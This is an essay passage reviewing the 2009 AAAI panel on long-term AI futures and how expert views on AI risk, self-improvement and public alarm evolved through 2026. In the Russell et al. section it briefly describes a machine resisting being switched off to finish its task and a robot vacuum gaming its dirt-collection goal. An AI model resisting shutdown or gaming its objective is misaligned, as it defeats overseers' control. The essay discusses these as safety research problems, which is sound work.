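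But Hibbard had found a real gap in the panel's message. The chairs contrasted radical outcomes, which the panel thought unlikely, with shorter-term challenges. A dictator with an obedient robot army fits neither category well, because nobody has lost control of the robots and the danger might be decades away. Telling people not to worry about runaway machines doesn't address this danger, but they could easily hear it as reassurance about AI in general. Hibbard wanted a public debate that didn't rely on film plots or "assurances that humans are in control".

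The panel's membership gave people another reason to question its reassurance about controlling machines. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen noted in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009) that nobody from the machine ethics community had attended the Asilomar meeting. They had just published a book on machine ethics, the study of how to build machines that behave morally. The panel did, however, review work on principles for guiding autonomous systems.

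### Did fear for funding shape the verdict?

Some people who followed Hanson and Yudkowsky's online exchange suspected that money had influenced the panel. One argued that groups warning of doom were raising funds by linking AI to the end of the world, which damaged the field's reputation. In this person's view, academics then felt their own funding was threatened and wrote papers to reassure the public.

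Another commenter assumed that agreeing with the popular fear would have led to funding cuts, and asked how this might have affected the panel's thinking. It could have done so without anyone being dishonest, because people may think of objections sooner when a conclusion would hurt them, and may mistake an unpopular argument for a weak one. The commenter also wondered whether the chairs would have known about members who found an intelligence explosion plausible. If they knew, they might have left those views out to avoid associating the other members with an embarrassing idea.

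There is no direct evidence that worries about funding affected the panel. The members whom journalists quoted in 2009 did not mention funding, but they did mention autonomous weapons, job losses and other subjects that people anxious about their grants might have avoided. Such worries could plausibly mislead a group of experts, though, and at least one AI researcher outside the panel complained that talk of dangerous AI was putting funding at risk.

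The panel's calls for more safety research also count against the suspicion, though less than they might seem to. AI researchers would probably have received much of the money, so a panel that cared only about funding could have made the same request. But the request meant admitting in public that experts needed better ways to predict what complex systems would do, and that some panellists thought the intelligence explosion deserved further study. A panel that wanted only to calm people had good reason to leave out both.

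There is better evidence that the chairs understated disagreement, especially McAllester's. Later summaries were more open about it. Grosz's 2015 slides include differences of opinion among AI researchers about loss of control in the panel's findings, and Horvitz's 2016 slides mention "differences" over the rise of superintelligence. The chairs evidently didn't silence McAllester, who spoke freely in 2009. A short summary of what most members think can easily leave out a minority view unintentionally, which explains the omission at least as well as money does.

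Even proof that the panel had a financial motive would not have shown that it was wrong. The same suspicion applies to organisations that warned of catastrophe, because they depended on donations and could gain from public fear.

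## What became of the panel's view, and did alarm harm AI research?

By 2015 several panel members were helping with larger efforts to study the risks of AI. Some had begun to disagree in public about how serious those risks were.

### Two successors

Horvitz proposed a hundred-year study, now called AI100, to Stanford University in early 2014, and the university accepted it that June. In his 2014 memo, he wrote that many of the concerns raised in 2009 would be hard to address "in a single setting", so AI100 recruits a new group of experts every five years. Loss of control was one of 18 topics he suggested for them. Four of the seven members of AI100's standing committee in 2016 had been on the panel, as had five of the 17 people who wrote AI100's first report.

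The other successor was the Future of Life Institute's open letter of January 2015, which more than 8,000 people signed. In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) set out the research the letter called for. They described their paper as "a natural continuation" of the panel and similar projects, and thanked Horvitz, Selman, Dietterich and Parkes for feedback. They also thanked Bill Hibbard, who had criticised the panel for trying to calm people.

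Russell and colleagues quoted the panel's doubts about an intelligence explosion, but they were more interested in its request for better ways to verify what complex systems will do. Verification only shows that a system meets its specification, and the specification may be wrong. If engineers tell a robot vacuum cleaner to pick up as much dirt as possible, it can follow that instruction by dumping its dirt and cleaning it up again. Their paper therefore also called for research on choosing the right requirements, on security against attackers and on keeping control of a system once it is running. Control is difficult because a machine has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it could not then finish its task.

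A self-improving machine might also be unable to check its own successor by the standard methods, because Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that a powerful formal system cannot, in the obvious way, prove that a similar system is reliable. Research on this problem is the sort of technical work on accelerating intelligence that some panellists had asked for in 2009.

Russell and colleagues also treated low probabilities differently from the panel. They compared safety research to home insurance, which is worth buying even though most houses never burn down. They thought few researchers would confidently call the chance of human-level AI negligible, and that this was enough to justify a modest investment. The comparison doesn't settle how much to spend, because a sensible premium depends on how likely a fire is.

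### Why the mood changed

Selman reported that about five years after the panel, sentiment had shifted among "a good fraction" of AI researchers because progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically. He thought the main cause was that machines were finally starting to see and hear, after more than fifty years of work. Researchers had developed many planning and reasoning methods that relied on some other system to describe the world, but no system could do that well. Selman said that even Stanley, the self-driving car that Sebastian Thrun's team built in 2005, drove "blind". Once perception improved, researchers could connect it to these older methods, which made them more useful.

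Much of the improvement came from deep learning, which trains large networks of simple units on data. Its core ideas dated from the mid-1980s, but they needed several orders of magnitude more data and computing power than anyone had then. Selman noted that nobody had predicted this success and that many researchers had moved away from neural networks. This counts against the panel's argument that no existing project seemed likely to lead to self-improving machines, because by 2009 much of the field had given up on what became the most important idea of the next decade.

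Selman still saw important unknowns, such as whether computers could acquire common sense. His example was the sentence "The large ball crashed right through the table because it was made of Styrofoam", where the reader must work out that "it" means the table. Chatbots now handle such sentences routinely. He also said that researchers had not agreed on what to do about human-level AI, although a growing number saw it approaching. He favoured building in safeguards, such as provable limits on a system's behaviour or a separate AI module to monitor it.

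Selman was giving his own impressions of his colleagues, and "a good fraction" could mean a fifth or a half. But he had co-chaired the panel, so he was well placed to notice a change.

### How the panellists diverged

Horvitz and Dietterich changed their view only partly. In January 2015 they published *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* as a guest post on the blog of the Computing Community Consortium, an American research body. According to the blog post *(misleading title removed)*, the BBC and other outlets covered it. That post associated the attention with "downplaying AI existential risks". A longer version, *Rise of Concerns About AI*, followed in October.

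The October article gives a technical reason for doubting an intelligence explosion, which the interim report did not. Dietterich and Horvitz wrote that such a process "runs counter to our current understandings" of the limits that computational complexity places on learning and reasoning. Complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. For some problems, the work appears to grow so fast that even a brilliant programmer with an enormous computer could solve only slightly larger cases. If designing better minds is like that, each generation of machines would gain less than the one before.

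The argument gives a reason to expect self-improvement to slow down eventually, but it doesn't establish the level of ability at which that would happen. Human brains face the same mathematical limits, and nothing in complexity theory implies that people are close to them. Dietterich and Horvitz seem to have recognised this. They admitted that nobody had explored the question formally, and allowed that self-design "might still lead to significant jumps in competencies".

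They argued that even a fairly stupid autonomous system could do great harm if people gave it control of weapons, financial markets or machines that synthesise biological molecules. Their priorities were software bugs, cyberattacks, badly worded instructions, awkward handovers between people and machines, and the effects of automation on jobs and wealth. But they wanted computer scientists to keep studying loss of control "via any pathway", even if the risk was very small and distant. They also wanted a "two-way channel" with the public, whereas the panel had mostly discussed what experts should tell people.

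Other panellists sounded more dismissive. Andrew Ng said in 2015 that he worried about AI turning evil about as much as he worried about overpopulation on Mars. In 2016 Oren Etzioni polled AAAI's fellows for MIT Technology Review, and 92.5 per cent of the 80 who replied thought superintelligence was more than 25 years away or would never arrive. Most of that group expected it to arrive eventually, and people can still worry about something that is decades away.

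Etzioni also co-wrote AI100's first report, published in September 2016. He and his co-authors found "no cause for concern" that AI was an imminent threat to humankind. They wrote that a race of superhuman robots was not on the horizon "or probably even possible", which went further than the panel, whose members had agreed that human-level AI was possible in principle. They also expected each application of AI to need years of specialised research. That description fit AI in 2016, but the report was meant to look ahead to 2030, and general-purpose chatbots had made it outdated well before then.

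### AAAI asks its members

AAAI's second presidential panel on the future of the field met between summer 2024 and spring 2025. Seven of its members had also served on the first: Dietterich, Etzioni, Horvitz, Mackworth, Selman, Stone and Tambe. This time AAAI also surveyed the wider community. According to the 2025 panel's report, 475 people responded, of whom 67 per cent worked or studied mainly in academia and 19 per cent in corporate research.

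The survey asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reported that 76 per cent thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce it. Seventy per cent opposed halting research until safety mechanisms were in place, but 82 per cent wanted public control of any AGI that private companies developed. Seventy-seven per cent prioritised an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*.

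Like the 2009 panel, these researchers doubted that existing methods would lead to human-level AI. Someone with that doubt could still expect AGI soon, because people might invent a better method, possibly with AI's help. The researchers were less relaxed than the panel about the consequences, since few people would want public control of something they considered harmless.

Vincent Conitzer and Stuart Russell, who chaired the report's chapter on ethics and safety, offer an explanation for the first panel's caution. They wrote that AI researchers had promised too much, lived through several AI winters and learned to avoid speculating about the future, which left the speculation to philosophers such as Nick Bostrom. They observed that many leading academics had since dropped this habit, for example by signing the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems. If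 they are right, AI experts' silence in 2009 was only weak evidence that there was nothing to worry about.

Another chapter, *AI Perception vs. Reality*, chaired by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, dealt with public opinion. Only 36 per cent of respondents, or about 170 people, answered its questions. Of these, 79 per cent disagreed that the current perception of AI's abilities matched reality, and 90 per cent said the mismatch was hindering research. Of those who answered, 74 per cent complained that hype was driving the direction of research. But respondents were asked "in what way" the mismatch was hindering research, which assumes that it was, and people who care about hype were probably more likely to answer.

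Brooks's chapter treats the mismatch as exaggeration. In Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI*, Henry Kautz, who chaired a different chapter, said instead that most of the public and most scientists, including AI researchers, underestimated the best systems, and that perceptions lagged "about a year or two behind the technology". Both could be right about different groups of people. Neither complaint was about the public fear of losing control that had worried the first panel.

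### Can AI improve itself now?

The panel's argument from the absence of projects no longer holds. OpenAI now measures how much of its own research AI can do, and discusses what the results mean for "recursive self-improvement" in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). It estimated that in October 2026 its agents completed 46 per cent of the tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reported that the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of tasks that involved writing code for inference, the process of running a trained model. OpenAI said people were "still central" to AI development.

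This is far from an explosion. Suppose agents did 46 per cent of all research work instantly, while people took as long as before over the other 54 per cent. A project would then finish about 1.85 times as fast. Even if agents did 90 per cent of the work, it would finish at most ten times as fast. The real gain from the October figures could be smaller, because people have to check what agents produce and probably give agents the tasks that suit them. It could also be larger if agents run useful experiments that people wouldn't have had time for.

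A success rate on short tasks also doesn't show whether improvements are getting harder to find, or whether agents can choose a good research direction and pursue it for a year. The panel was right that no intelligence explosion would happen in the following 17 years, but the first step in Good's argument, machines helping to design better machines, is now part of ordinary work at a leading company.

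### Warnings from inside the field

The warnings no longer come mainly from outside the field. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that two current employees of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed a statement on superintelligence in October 2025. It also reported that staff from leading laboratories had published an earlier letter asking companies to be more open about risks. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

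In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also described the growing dangers of faster progress and called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules (Kahn, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, 2026). Insiders can be wrong, and Conitzer and Russell mention the suspicion that companies talk about extreme outcomes to make their products seem more important. But futurists and film-makers are no longer the only people who fear losing control of AI.

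### Did fear of catastrophe crowd out nearer problems?

The interim report's main complaint about radical outcomes was that they drew attention away from practical problems. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested a version of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about present harms or about benefits. The researchers compared how much each group worried about different risks.

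The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. Participants were more concerned about these harms than about catastrophe throughout. Gilardi told the University of Zurich that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'". The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* notes that Hoes called existential risk "sci-fi doom" when announcing the results. She evidently had little sympathy for the people her findings helped, so she is less likely to have been looking for this answer.

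The experiments measured what individuals said shortly after reading headlines. Newspapers have limited space and parliaments have limited time, so catastrophe could still crowd out other subjects there without changing what readers worry about. But the panel wrote about ordinary people's concern, and the best available evidence suggests that catastrophe doesn't crowd out their other worries.

Talk of extinction may also have less effect on the public than the panel feared. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argued that such talk had failed to produce lasting public engagement, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to imagine. They tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise concern more.

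### What turned people against AI?

The 2026 US midterm elections fit that pattern. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), found that candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, electricity bills that people blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. The panel had wanted people to think more about problems like these, which they can see in their own towns and homes.

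So Paul Berg's fear of entrenched opposition may be coming true, but over concerns such as electricity bills, which reassurance about superintelligence would hardly have eased. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), however, the news site Transformer judged that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also reported that the AI industry's campaign groups had done poorly while groups favouring AI safety had done well, so worries about catastrophe may have played some part.

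### Did fear slow research?

The clearest prediction of this kind is in AI100's 2016 report, which warned that if society approached AI mainly with "fear and suspicion", the resulting missteps would slow AI's development or drive it underground, and would hinder work on safety. Horvitz had raised the possibility of a shutdown two years earlier.

Nothing like a shutdown has happened. In the mid-2010s, Selman described commercial interest in AI "at a scale never seen before in our field", and it has grown enormously since. By November 2026 the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in a single year, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). Fear did not dominate the press early in this period either. Brooks's chapter cites a 2017 study by Ethan Fast and Horvitz, which found thirty years of public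 discussion consistently more optimistic than pessimistic, even as concern about losing control grew.

This doesn't prove that alarm did no damage. Impressive progress both attracts investors and frightens people, so investment and alarm would rise together even if alarm discouraged some investors. Suppose spending grew a hundredfold but would have grown 120-fold without alarm. Alarm would then have reduced spending by a sixth, even though the figures still showed a boom. Alarm could also have helped the field, because some people entered or funded it to make AI safer.

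There have been some deliberate delays. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend). Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

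That is a small setback, and it only counts as a harm if the precautions were unnecessary. The delay came from a company that builds the technology, whereas the panel had worried about frightened non-experts. The delay also gave safety work more time, while AI100 had expected fear to impede such work.

Horvitz worried about slow adoption in hospitals, which a national total could still hide. To find out whether fear causes such delays, researchers would need to compare similar hospitals whose staff and patients differ in how much they fear AI, and rule out money, regulation and software quality as explanations for any difference in adoption.
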